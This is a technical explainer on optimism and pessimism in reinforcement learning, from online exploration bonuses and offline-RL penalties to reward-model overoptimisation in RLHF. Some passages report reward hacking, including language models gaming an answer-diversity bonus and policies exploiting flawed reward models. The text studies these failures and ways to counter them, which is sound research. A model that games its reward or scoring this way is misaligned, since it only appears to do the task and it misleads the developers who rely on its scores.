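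If rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent following a plan with a 5% chance of reaching something unknown loses at most 0.05 per step. If the chance is much higher, the agent may lose more, but it will soon learn something. There are only finitely many unknown actions, so these larger losses eventually stop.

The proof requires a very large number of visits before an action counts as known. For ten states, a plan of ten steps, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, it requires 64 billion visits to each action. R-max also treats an action as completely unknown until the last of these visits, which wastes the information from the earlier ones.

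*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a confidence set of models around its estimated rewards and transition probabilities. It searches for the policy and the model from that set that together give the highest average reward. The search, called extended value iteration, treats the choice of model as part of the agent's action, so in each state the agent picks both an action and the most favorable plausible transition probabilities for that action. This turns the problem into a single larger MDP, which a standard method can solve.

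Suppose the agent estimates from its data that an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. The confidence set allows the probabilities to change by 0.2 in total, counting both increases and decreases. The friendliest model in the set moves 0.1 of the probability from the bad state to the good one, so the action is worth 8 instead of 7. The agent follows the resulting policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, then updates the confidence set and plans again.

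### A friendly model is the same as a bonus

Researchers used to treat UCRL2 and methods that add a bonus to each value as two separate families. Searching for the friendliest model makes the probability theory simpler, but it is hard to compute. Adding bonuses is easy to compute, since the agent can work backwards from the last step as usual, but the proofs are messier. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that every method of the first kind has an equivalent of the second kind. They consider tasks divided into episodes of a fixed length H. The optimistic value of a state s is

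V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p̂(s′) V(s′) + b(s,a) ],

where p̂ gives the estimated probabilities of the next state and b(s,a) is the bonus. The bonus is the most that the expected value of the next state could rise if a helper changed p̂ within the confidence set. In the example above, b is 1. The later values V(s′) include bonuses of their own, so the prospect of learning something ten steps away makes the first step towards it more attractive.

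This is hard to prove because the agent chooses a policy and a model at the same time, and the two are multiplied together in the equations. Neu and Pike-Burke replace them with a single quantity, the probability of visiting a state, taking an action there and moving to a given next state. The problem then becomes convex, and convex duality turns the search over models into the equation above. Their result covers most of the usual measures of distance between probability distributions.

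They also obtain a regret bound with both a helper and a foe. The penalty at each step is the most that a foe could lower the expected optimistic value of the next state by choosing a model from the same confidence set. Apart from a term for luck, the agent's total regret is at most the sum of the bonuses and penalties for the actions it took. The agent therefore loses much only where the friendliest and most hostile models disagree, and its visits there reduce the disagreement.

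Adding the bonus directly has also led to better guarantees. Neu and Pike-Burke list one such method, UCB-VI, whose regret grows at the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, H√(SAT) for S states, A actions, T steps and episodes of length H. Steier reports that the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best is also settled, at about SAH³/ε². With ten states, two actions and 20-step episodes with a reward of up to 1 per step, getting within 1 of the best total reward takes on the order of 160,000 episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

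### Optimism without a helper

The optimist acts as if a helper had chosen the model, but none of these guarantees depends on there being one. UCB1's bound holds for any arms with rewards between 0 and 1, even if every uncertain arm is as bad as its interval allows. The proof requires only that the intervals usually contain the true averages.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove their result even for games with a real opponent. The opponent can steer the agent away from unknown actions, but only by keeping it among known ones, where the model is accurate and the agent earns what it planned to. Their agent is optimistic about payoffs it has never seen and pessimistic about the opponent's moves. The benchmark is the reward it could guarantee against the worst opponent. The result requires that the rules of the game stay fixed and that the agent can see the opponent's past moves.

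So an optimistic assumption can be useful even when it is false, whereas in Ortega and Legg's friendly bandit it worked because the environment did help the agent.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, defend optimism by arguing that an agent that can keep trying can rationally choose an option whose return is between 0.2 and 0.85 over one whose return is between 0.7 and 0.8. If all values in each range are equally likely, the averages are 0.525 and 0.75, so the first option would be the wrong choice for an agent that chose only once.

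Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a safer option that returns exactly 0.75 and an uncertain one whose return is revealed by a single trial. On average, the trial returns 0.225 less than the safer option would. About 15% of the time, the uncertain option turns out to be better, and the agent keeps it. Averaged over all cases, this adds about 0.0077 to the return of every later round, so the agent recovers the expected loss from the trial if at least 30 rounds follow. An agent with five rounds left should choose the safer option, but a simple optimist would try the uncertain one anyway, because its rule doesn't account for how many rounds remain.

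An agent that could plan its whole life in advance would account for the later value of information and would not need optimism. Sunehag and Hutter accept that such an agent should simply maximise expected reward. Optimism is for agents that can plan only a short way ahead and would otherwise undervalue information that leads to reward later.

### What the agent needs instead

Optimism does depend on four other features of the environment.

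An arm's payoffs have to reflect its true average, or its index will not come down when it should. Someone who can manipulate the payoffs can keep a bad arm attractive indefinitely. The payoffs don't have to be independent of each other; Auer and colleagues require only that the expected payoff of each pull, given the earlier payoffs, equals the arm's true average.

UCRL2's √T regret bound assumes a fixed environment, because old data can mislead an agent when the environment changes. Jaksch and colleagues handle a limited number of changes by restarting UCRL2 on a schedule and discarding what it has learned. Regret then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, though the full bounds include other factors. They also cite a result by Yu and colleagues that an opponent who sets rewards in response to the learner's past actions can make the learner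 lose a constant amount per step.

Optimism suits problems where the agent's mistakes do little harm. In the 10,000-round example, UCB1's guarantee allows about 465 pulls of the worse arm. That is acceptable if each pull shows an advertisement, but not if it gives a patient a harmful treatment. Steier objects to regret as a measure for this reason, because averaging over mistakes doesn't help the patient or the self-driving car passenger harmed by one of them.

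An action in an MDP may take the agent somewhere bad. Jaksch and colleagues use the diameter, D, to measure how hard it can be to get back. D is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. In a corridor of ten rooms where every move succeeds, D is 9. If half of the moves fail and leave the agent where it is, D is 18. If the corridor contains a one-way door, D is infinite.

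With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 D S √( A T log(T/δ) ).

This bound is infinite when the diameter is infinite, so it guarantees nothing in environments with traps. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, because Jaksch and colleagues also prove that any algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some MDP with diameter D. The upper bound is very loose in practice. For the corridor with a diameter of 9, two actions and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 430 million steps.

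### Bonuses without counts

All these methods count how often the agent has tried something. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so it needs another measure of uncertainty. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values or policies, relies on heuristics for exploration. Making exploration stable, safe and efficient at the same time remains an open problem.

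One common substitute is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. *SOMBRL* (2025) describes a method that adds a learned model's uncertainty to the reward, and gives regret bounds for continuous states and actions. The method did best in all the paper's own comparisons, which included control from images and a test on a physical system.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, investigated why such estimates often fail. They used networks that each combine a trainable part with a fixed random part. Training cancels out the random part wherever there are data, so the networks agree there and differ elsewhere. They found three problems:

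- With the usual random networks, the disagreement vanished in the gaps between clusters of data. An agent relying on it would treat places it had never visited as familiar.
- The random parts leaked into the value estimates as noise, which grew worse as each estimate was used to train others.
- The bonus changes as the agent learns, and the networks gradually lost the ability to keep up. In a maze with no rewards, more and more of their units became inactive and the agent stopped reaching new places.

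Their method, DEVOTE, uses random functions that vary more predictably with distance, trains the reward and the uncertainty separately, and periodically resets parts of some networks. They report that it reached more new states and earned more reward than other strong exploration methods. The vanishing disagreement is the most serious problem for an optimistic agent, because if it is wrongly confident about a place, it has no reason to explore it.

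### Noise that looks like something to learn

An optimist seeks out uncertain options only if they might be good. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an optimist has no reason to try an option worth between 0 and 0.3 if another is worth at least 0.7. Many exploration methods drop this restriction and reward the agent for uncertainty itself, often because the real reward is too rare to guide it. These methods can fail badly if they measure the wrong kind of uncertainty.

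The standard example is a television showing static. A curious agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can watch it forever, because it can never predict the next picture. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) recreates the problem in a 30-by-30 grid, where every visit to one half produces 200 random binary pixels. Even a perfect model has a prediction error of about 7.07 there, while its error in the other half can fall to zero. An agent rewarded for errors therefore has more reason to stay in the noisy half as it learns the other.

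UCB1 does not have this problem, because its bonus depends on the number of pulls. After a million flips of a fair coin, the squared error in predicting the next flip is still 0.25, but UCB1's bonus for the coin is about 0.005. But counting works only if the agent can recognise where it is. If it counts pictures instead of places, 200 random pixels can produce about 10⁶⁰ different pictures, so nearly every picture it sees is new.

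Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates what the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is this estimate minus the current error. For TV static, the two are equal on average, so the bonus is about zero. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the expected bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

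In their tests, agents using this bonus explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using earlier methods. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem. Another weakness of rewarding progress is that the agent gets no bonus for anything the model could learn eventually but is making no progress on now.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a bonus of 1/√N for a final answer that a language model has already given N times to the same question. The model could collect this bonus by attaching unusual answers to unchanged reasoning. To prevent this "bonus hacking", the training update applies only to the reasoning before the final answer.

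When the reward is an estimate fitted to human preferences, an optimistic method can add a bonus to that estimate and collect new judgments on the responses it favours. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives one such algorithm. But *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that several existing bonuses can push the model back towards responses that were already likely under its reference model, the fixed model that training keeps it close to. This happens because these methods also include the penalty for departing from the reference model in the bonus, so the bonus discourages the unfamiliar responses it was supposed to promote.

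## Why pessimism works when the data are fixed

An offline agent chooses its policy once, from a fixed log, so if it overestimates an option, the error remains for as long as it uses the policy. A bonus for uncertainty serves no purpose here, because the agent never gets the information that would justify it.

An agent that trusts its estimates without adding a bonus still tends to choose options it has overestimated. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and an overestimated option is more likely to come out highest. Buckman and colleagues call this effect by its existing name, the optimizer's curse. It can occur even when the environment isn't hostile and the estimator is unbiased.

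### A hundred arms

Suppose every pull gives a reward of either 0 or 1. A log contains 1,000 pulls of one arm, whose true average reward is 0.6, and one pull of each of 99 other arms, each with a true average of 0.3. About 30 of the 99 will have given a reward of 1 on their only pull, so their average in the log is 1. The chance that none of them did is 0.7⁹⁹, or about 5 in 10 quadrillion.

An agent that picks the highest average therefore almost certainly picks one of these 30 arms. It expects a payoff of 1 but gets 0.3 on average, so it loses 0.3 per use compared with the first arm. The table shows what the other two rules do, using Hoeffding half-widths that hold simultaneously for all 100 arms with 95% confidence.

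| Arm | Average in the log | Lower bound | Upper bound | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pulls | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| One pull, which paid 1 | 1 | −1.04 | 3.04 | 0.3 |
| One pull, which paid 0 | 0 | −2.04 | 2.04 | 0.3 |

The pessimist picks the first arm and can count on at least 0.54. The optimist picks one of the 30, like the agent that compares averages. A much smaller penalty would also have selected the first arm. With a term of the form c/√n, any c below about −0.41 is enough.

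Starting from the same point, an online agent that compared averages would drop each of the 30 arms after about two more pulls and lose about 20 units in total. The offline agent loses that much in its first 67 uses and keeps losing after that.

Averaging over models helps only if the prior is sceptical enough. If an agent starts by treating every average payoff between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a single payoff of 1 raises its estimate for that arm to 0.67, and it makes the same mistake of choosing that arm. With the earlier prior of 20 imaginary pulls averaging 0.50, the same payoff raises the estimate to only 0.52, so the agent picks the first arm.

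Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that picking the arm with the highest average reward can fail even when the log is large. For any log size of at least 500 pulls, they can construct a bandit where the best arm accounts for at least 90% of the expected data, but picking the highest average still has an expected loss of almost 0.3.

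### The agent as its own opponent

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) attributes the problem to a spurious correlation. If the agent had chosen an arm before looking at the log, the log would give an unbiased estimate of that arm's payoff. But the agent uses the same data to choose the arm and to estimate its payoff, so its choice depends on the errors in the data. Suppose 100 arms all have a true average payoff of 0 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest average in the log is about 2.5 if each arm was pulled once, and about 0.025 if each was pulled 10,000 times.

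The foe who pushes every payoff to the bottom of its interval therefore stands in for the effect of the agent's own maximisation. The payoffs of the 99 arms were fair draws, but an agent that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is much too high. Imagining a foe helps because the foe lowers estimates most where the logged data allow the largest overestimates.

Larger problems have more policies whose values can be overestimated. An MDP with only 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic policies. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks are usually close to the worst case for an agent that treats the estimates from its data as accurate. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most policies, so the one with the most overestimated value is probably bad. They add that researchers have often observed overestimation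 on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, usually with poor performance.

### Why only the best option's uncertainty counts

Call an arm's half-width b, and suppose every interval contains the true average. A pessimist's loss then has a simple limit:

1. The arm it picks is worth at least that arm's lower bound.
2. This lower bound is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound, or the pessimist would have picked the best arm.
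3. The best arm's lower bound is at most 2b below its true average.

The loss is therefore at most twice the half-width of the best arm's confidence interval. Xiao and colleagues regard this inequality as folklore and note that proofs for upper-confidence methods use the same logic. For an optimist, the same steps bound the loss by twice the half-width of the interval for the arm it picked. That bound is useful online, where pulling the arm narrows its interval, but not offline, where the interval stays the same and the optimist favors arms with wide intervals.

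In the hundred-arm example, the pessimist's limit is 0.13. The poorly sampled arms affect it only because all the intervals must hold at once. With a million arms instead of 100, the limit rises only to 0.19.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the argument to problems with several steps. Their method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works on episodes of fixed length H and starts from the last step. At each step it estimates, from the log, the reward for an action plus the value of the state that follows. It subtracts a penalty, limits the result to the range of total rewards still possible, and picks the action with the highest result. The step before then uses these lowered values:

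V(s) = max over a of [ r̂(s,a) + Σ p̂(s′) V(s′) − b(s,a) ].

This is the optimistic equation with the bonus b turned into a penalty and an estimated reward r̂ in place of r. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error of the one-step estimate for every state, action and step.

The proof divides the loss of the learned policy into three parts:

- the overestimates along the learned policy's own path, which is the spurious correlation;
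- the underestimates along the best policy's path, which Jin and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty;
- the optimisation error, which compares the estimated values of the actions the two policies choose on the best policy's path.

The last part is never positive if the agent always takes the action it rates highest. In the hundred-arm example, the agent that compares averages overestimates its chosen arm by 0.7, estimates the best arm about correctly, and rates its chosen arm 0.4 above the best one. The parts are therefore 0.7, about 0 and −0.4, which add up to the loss of 0.3.

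A sufficient penalty removes the first part, because no estimate is then higher than it should be. It does so at the expense of the second part, since it also lowers the estimates on the best policy's path, by at most twice the penalty at each step. This leaves

loss ≤ 2 × the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

Pessimism is worthwhile because it replaces overestimates, which matter for any policy the agent might choose by mistake, with underestimates, which matter only for the best policy. Suppose the best path has three steps with certain outcomes, and the log contains 400, 100 and 25 visits to them. The penalties are then about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 times a common factor. Their sum sets the limit on how much worse the agent's policy can be than the best one, and the least visited step contributes more than half of it. The number of visits to actions off this path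 doesn't affect the sum, and the agent doesn't need to know which path is best.

The learned policy can therefore be much better than the one that produced the log. Many bad decisions in the log don't weaken this bound if the log also contains enough good ones. The bound holds even if the people or programs that collected the data chose their actions adversarially.

The data must, however, come from the same MDP that the agent will face, and the rewards and next states in the log must depend only on the recorded states and actions. A medical log can violate the second condition. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked strong, and the log omits how patients looked, the treatment will seem better than it is. The penalty does not correct this bias, and it shrinks with more data.

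For large problems, Jin and colleagues describe each state and action by d numerical features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty is then large for combinations of features that are rare in the log. They also prove a lower limit on the loss of any method. It has the same form as PEVI's upper limit but is smaller by a factor of about dH, where H is the number of steps, apart from constants and logarithms. With 20 features and 20 steps that factor is 400, so the two limits show where the loss comes from but bound its size only loosely.

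### Covering one policy instead of all of them

In offline theory, a ratio C(π) measures how well the log covers a policy π. Each state-action pair makes up some share of π's visits and some share of the log, and C(π) is the largest ratio of the first share to the second. Rashidinejad and colleagues call it the concentrability coefficient. A value of 1 means the log has the same mix of states and actions as π would produce, and an infinite value means π visits a state-action pair that never appears in the log.

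For a bandit, C is one divided by an arm's share of the log. In the hundred-arm example, it is about 1.1 for the first arm and 1,099 for each of the others. Estimation errors grow in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the size of the log. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.03 for the first arm and 1 for each of the others, which is as large as the whole range of payoffs.

Older guarantees for offline learning depended on the largest C of any policy. Jiang and Xie explain that this is because the loss of a method without a penalty depends on its errors on both the best policy's path and the learned policy's path. Requiring data on good behaviour is reasonable, but the learned policy depends on chance, so the log is only sure to cover it if it covers every policy. Pessimism makes overestimates on the learned policy's path unlikely, so the log only needs to cover the best policy.

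Covering every policy can be impossible even for someone who designs the log. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, and however the designer divides the data among them, some path has a C of at least a million. A log of competent behaviour could still have a C close to 1 for the best path.

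The same proof works for any comparison policy, not only the best one. If the best policy is missing from the log, a pessimistic method still does nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers adequately.

### When the agent cannot count

When the agent has no counts to use, as with the robot's camera images, it has to fit value functions from a limited class, such as neural networks, and it's hard to set the right penalty for each image. The agent also can't subtract the error limit for each policy, because that limit depends on C(π), which it can't calculate without knowing how the environment behaves.

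Jiang and Xie describe Bellman-consistent pessimism, a solution that Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021. A policy's true value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that an action's value equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For each policy, the method keeps every function in the class that satisfies this equation on the logged data to within a small tolerance. It then finds the lowest value that any of these functions gives the starting state, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

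The adversary in this method must choose one value function that fits the whole log, whereas PEVI's adversary can lower each estimate separately. The loss depends on C only for the comparison policy, and the agent doesn't need to know C.

Checking every policy is too slow, so Xie and colleagues also gave a faster version. The agent starts by acting at random. In each round, the foe finds the lowest consistent value function for the agent's current policy, and the agent then shifts probability towards actions with higher values, as Ortega and Legg's players do. After the last round, the agent picks a policy at random from all the rounds for each episode. If the value functions are linear in known features, the foe's task is a quadratic problem that standard software can solve. For neural networks, it is less clear whether an efficient solution exists.

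The guarantee also requires that applying the comparison policy's Bellman operator to any function in the function class gives another function in the class. Adding functions to the class can break this condition, so a larger network is not always safer.

### The first practical methods

Practical versions of pessimism came before most of this theory. Three influential ones date from 2020:

- MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, trains several models of the environment on the log. Where the models disagree strongly, it assumes that the action leads to an imaginary state with a very low reward. This is R-max with the sign reversed.
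- MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, also learns a model, but lets the agent continue through uncertain places and subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each reward.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL), by Kumar and colleagues, doesn't use a model of the environment. During training it pushes down the estimated values of actions that the agent is inclined to take and pushes up those of actions in the log, so unfamiliar actions end up looking poor.

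Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) made the usual value update more conservative in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*. They showed that, in certain settings, the modified update finds roughly the best policy within the states and actions the log covers.

Other methods penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour in the log, whatever the quality of the data. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to using a very crude measure of uncertainty. Such a method may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the penalty doesn't shrink as data are added. In their version, the method only imitates the logged behaviour once the weight on the penalty reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. That is just 1% of the full penalty when γ is 0.99.

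Steier reports that Li and colleagues have since settled how much data a model-based method needs in small problems, where the agent can list all the states. But he considers offline learning with an imperfect class of models or value functions poorly understood. Practitioners also have to choose a network and the size of the penalty without testing the candidates in the environment, which Jiang and Xie describe as highly challenging.

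### The dispute over minimax optimality

Jin and colleagues call pessimism minimax optimal for linear problems, meaning that no method has a much better worst case. Xiao and colleagues argue that pessimism is not unique in this respect. For a bandit with a fixed log, they prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls of the least sampled arm. The worst case is this severe because that arm may be the best one. Methods that add a bonus to each arm's average, subtract a penalty from it or use the average alone all nearly reach this limit, so worst-case performance alone is no reason to prefer pessimism.

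In the hundred-arm log the least sampled arm has one pull, so no method can guarantee much, and the three rules do equally badly by that standard. Suppose the 99 arms had a true average of 0.9 instead of 0.3. The pessimist would still pick the first arm and lose 0.3 per use, while the agent that compares averages would almost certainly pick an arm worth 0.9 and lose nothing.

An agent that looked at all the arms together could tell these two worlds apart, because about 89 of the 99 arms would have returned 1 in one world, compared with about 30 arms in the other. The rules that Xiao and colleagues compare can't use this clue, since they score each arm only from its own pulls. But the clue disappears if only one of the 99 arms is worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0.3. The pessimist again loses 0.3, while the agent that compares averages picks among the roughly 30 arms that returned 1, usually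 misses the good one, and loses about 0.58 on average.

A finer standard would require a method to come close, on every problem, to the best that any reasonable method could do on that problem. Online methods can meet a standard of this kind, but Xiao and colleagues prove that offline methods can't. Their proof uses two arms and two possible worlds. The first arm is better in one world, and the second is better by the same amount in the other.

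Suppose the gap is three times the standard deviation of the measured difference between the arms. An even-handed rule then picks the wrong arm with probability about 0.00135 in both worlds. A rule that favours the first arm by one standard deviation has an error rate of 0.00003 in the first world and 0.023 in the second. This rule still counts as reasonable because its overall worst case is acceptable. In the first world, the even-handed rule's error rate is therefore over 40 times that of a reasonable rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

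This result is about ratios, and a rule many times worse than the best one may still lose almost nothing, because the even-handed rule's errors become extremely rare as the data grow. The theorem rules out one way of ranking offline methods, but it doesn't show that a pessimistic rule will lose much on large logs.

Xiao and colleagues do find a standard that favors pessimism. They divide a method's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when you already know which arm is best, so a loss counts for less if the data contain few pulls of that arm. By this measure the lower-bound rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. In the original hundred-arm example, the average of the first arm's 1,000 pulls is typically off by about 0.012, so a loss of 0.3 is about 24 times the difficulty. If the other 99 arms are worth 0.9, the single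 pull of any of them is off by 0.18 on average, and the pessimist's loss of 0.3 is less than twice that.

Offering this as an independent argument for pessimism would be circular, and Xiao and colleagues present it as a description of when pessimism helps. The positive results include a similar condition. Jin and colleagues' lower bound compares the loss with the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Rashidinejad and colleagues take the worst case only over bandits in which the best arm makes up at least a given share of the logged data. Within that class, picking the arm with the highest observed average reward is far from optimal. Buckman and colleagues' bound is small only when some good policy has low uncertainty.

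The theorems don't contradict each other, because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. A designer can choose the appropriate set by asking who produced the log. Doctors, drivers and teachers usually try to do well, so their records probably contain many sensible decisions. A log from an unknown or incompetent source may not, so the rules remain tied in the worst case.

Even when the source of the data is unknown, pessimism has some advantage if there are many arms, because it needs only one good arm to be well sampled, whereas optimism needs good data on all the worse arms. If a log samples a random five of ten arms heavily and the others once, pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, pessimism and optimism each did best on half of the two-armed problems, but pessimism's share approached 100% as the number of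 arms grew.

### What pessimism costs

Imitation can beat pessimism when the log is good enough. If the best arm accounts for more than half of the pulls, an agent can ignore the payoffs and pick the arm that appears most often. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected loss of this rule falls exponentially with the size of the log. When the best arm accounts for two thirds of a 200-pull log, the loss is below 0.00001. Their guarantee for the lower-bound rule has the form √(C/n), which is about 0.09 here before constants and logarithms. The collector's choices contain information missing from the payoffs, but the lower-bound rule uses those choices only to set the size of its penalty.

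A larger penalty makes the rule behave more like imitation, but it then performs worse on logs where the best arm is in the minority. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting is optimal both for these logs and for logs where the best arm is in the majority. Imitation fails completely when the best arm is in the minority. It also does worse when a few expert examples are mixed with many random ones, but Buckman and colleagues say this hardly affects a pessimistic method.

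The conflict disappears when the agent faces at least two situations and must choose an arm for each. The lower-bound rule is then optimal, up to logarithms, across the range from expert to mixed data, even if the agent doesn't know which kind it has. With expert data, the rule's loss falls in proportion to 1/n. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of MDPs.

Pessimism can also ignore useful evidence when the log is informative but covers the arms unevenly. Suppose one arm has 10,000 pulls and a true average of 0.6, and another has 100 pulls and a true average of 0.7. A pessimistic rule that subtracts each arm's 95% half-width (0.014 and 0.136) from its observed average picks the worse arm about 68% of the time and loses about 0.07 on average. Comparing the observed averages without the penalty picks the better arm more than 98% of the time. If both arms had the same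 number of pulls, their penalties would be equal and both rules would pick the same arm.

Halving the penalty reduces the pessimist's average loss in this example to about 0.02, and the pessimist still selects the right arm in the hundred-arm example. Buckman and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise, saying that the best amount of pessimism generally lies between none and the full penalty. Their worst-case limit doesn't support that recommendation. It contains (1 + α) times the uncertainty of a good policy plus (1 − α) times the largest uncertainty of any policy, where α is the fraction of the full penalty. Raising α can never increase this total, so the argument for a smaller penalty has to rest on typical problems rather than the worst case.

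If the log doesn't cover the best policy, a pessimistic method loses the full difference in performance between that policy and the best one the log covers. More data from the same source won't help if the source never tries the missing actions. In a hospital that has always used two mediocre treatments, a pessimistic method will recommend the better of the two, however promising a third might be. An optimistic method would recommend the third treatment for every patient without evidence, and with fixed data it would have no way to correct a mistake.

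A designer may do better to follow neither recommendation. Steier advises estimating how well the log covers a proposed policy before deploying it. If the coverage is poor, he recommends reporting a range for the policy's value and waiting for more data.

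## Pessimism about a learned reward

The effects of a language model's actions are almost completely predictable, because each word it picks is added to the text so far, but the reward is uncertain. Developers want responses that people would judge to be good, but they cannot ask people about every response, so they train against a reward model, a network fitted to a limited number of human judgments. Like the agent with a hundred logged arms, the language model then tends to settle on options whose reward is overestimated.

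### How a score replaces the annotators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit the reward model so that its scores predict these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with score r₁ beats one with score r₂ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

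A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

The last step changes the policy, here the language model itself, so that its responses score higher. Developers commonly use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps, and maximise

E[r] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model that the policy started from and β is the price of moving away from it. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the model unchanged. It generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

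With either method, more optimisation often improves the responses at first and later makes them worse, even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among a small language model's answers to school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates per problem. A larger set contains more answers unlike the reward model's training data, and the scores for those answers are less reliable.

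A pessimist about the reward therefore assumes that the reward model errs in whichever direction training pushes the policy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls this "semi-adversarial". As in offline learning, the imagined adversary represents the optimisation itself.

### Three rules and one formula

An ordinary reward model gives one number and no measure of its uncertainty. Developers can get a rough measure by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, test three ways of turning those scores into a single reward:

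- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Taking the mean of the models' scores offers little protection if one model gives a bad response a huge score, while taking the minimum works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response.

These rules make sense only if the reward models' scores are comparable. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model could add 5 to its score for every response to a prompt and still predict the same choices. Its score would then rarely be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

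Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules come from the effective value with η at or below zero. Each reward model starts out equally likely to be right, and the foe shifts weight towards the models with the lowest scores. The first two rules are the effective value's limits, the mean as η tends to 0 and the minimum as η tends to minus infinity. The third rule is its Gaussian formula, the mean plus ησ²/2, with λ = −η/2.

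Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response +1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64.

| η | Weight on the two low models | Exact effective value | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| −8 | almost 100% | −0.80 | −1.96 |

At η = −8, the foe moves nearly all the weight to the two low models, which lowers the average to −1. The penalty for this shift, (log 5)/8 or about 0.20, raises the effective value to −0.80. When η is below −5, the Gaussian formula gives a value below all ten scores, just as it gave a value below both payoffs of the fair coin.

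Even at η = −1, the approximation can change the agent's choice. If all ten models give a second response 0.2, the agent chooses the first response when it uses the Gaussian formula but the second when it uses the exact value. The first response's exact value is lower than its Gaussian approximation because its scores are lopsided.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for ensembles of three to ten models, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from so few scores. With five models, even the estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71%.

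They also suggest a default strength for the penalty, which sets the foe's price equal to β and makes λ equal to 1/(2β). They acknowledge that the two prices serve different purposes and need not be equal. The default can be extreme. Coste and colleagues used values such as β = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 in their PPO runs, but the default for that β is λ = 50, which would give the disputed response in the example a reward of −31.4.

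### What ensembles achieved

Human labels are expensive, so Coste and colleagues followed a design by Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and used these models to steer a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Because the gold model can score any response, they could see when further optimisation began to make the responses worse.

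In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved on the average single reward model's final gold score by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble mean still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by either of the two pessimistic rules did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, the penalty had to be β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

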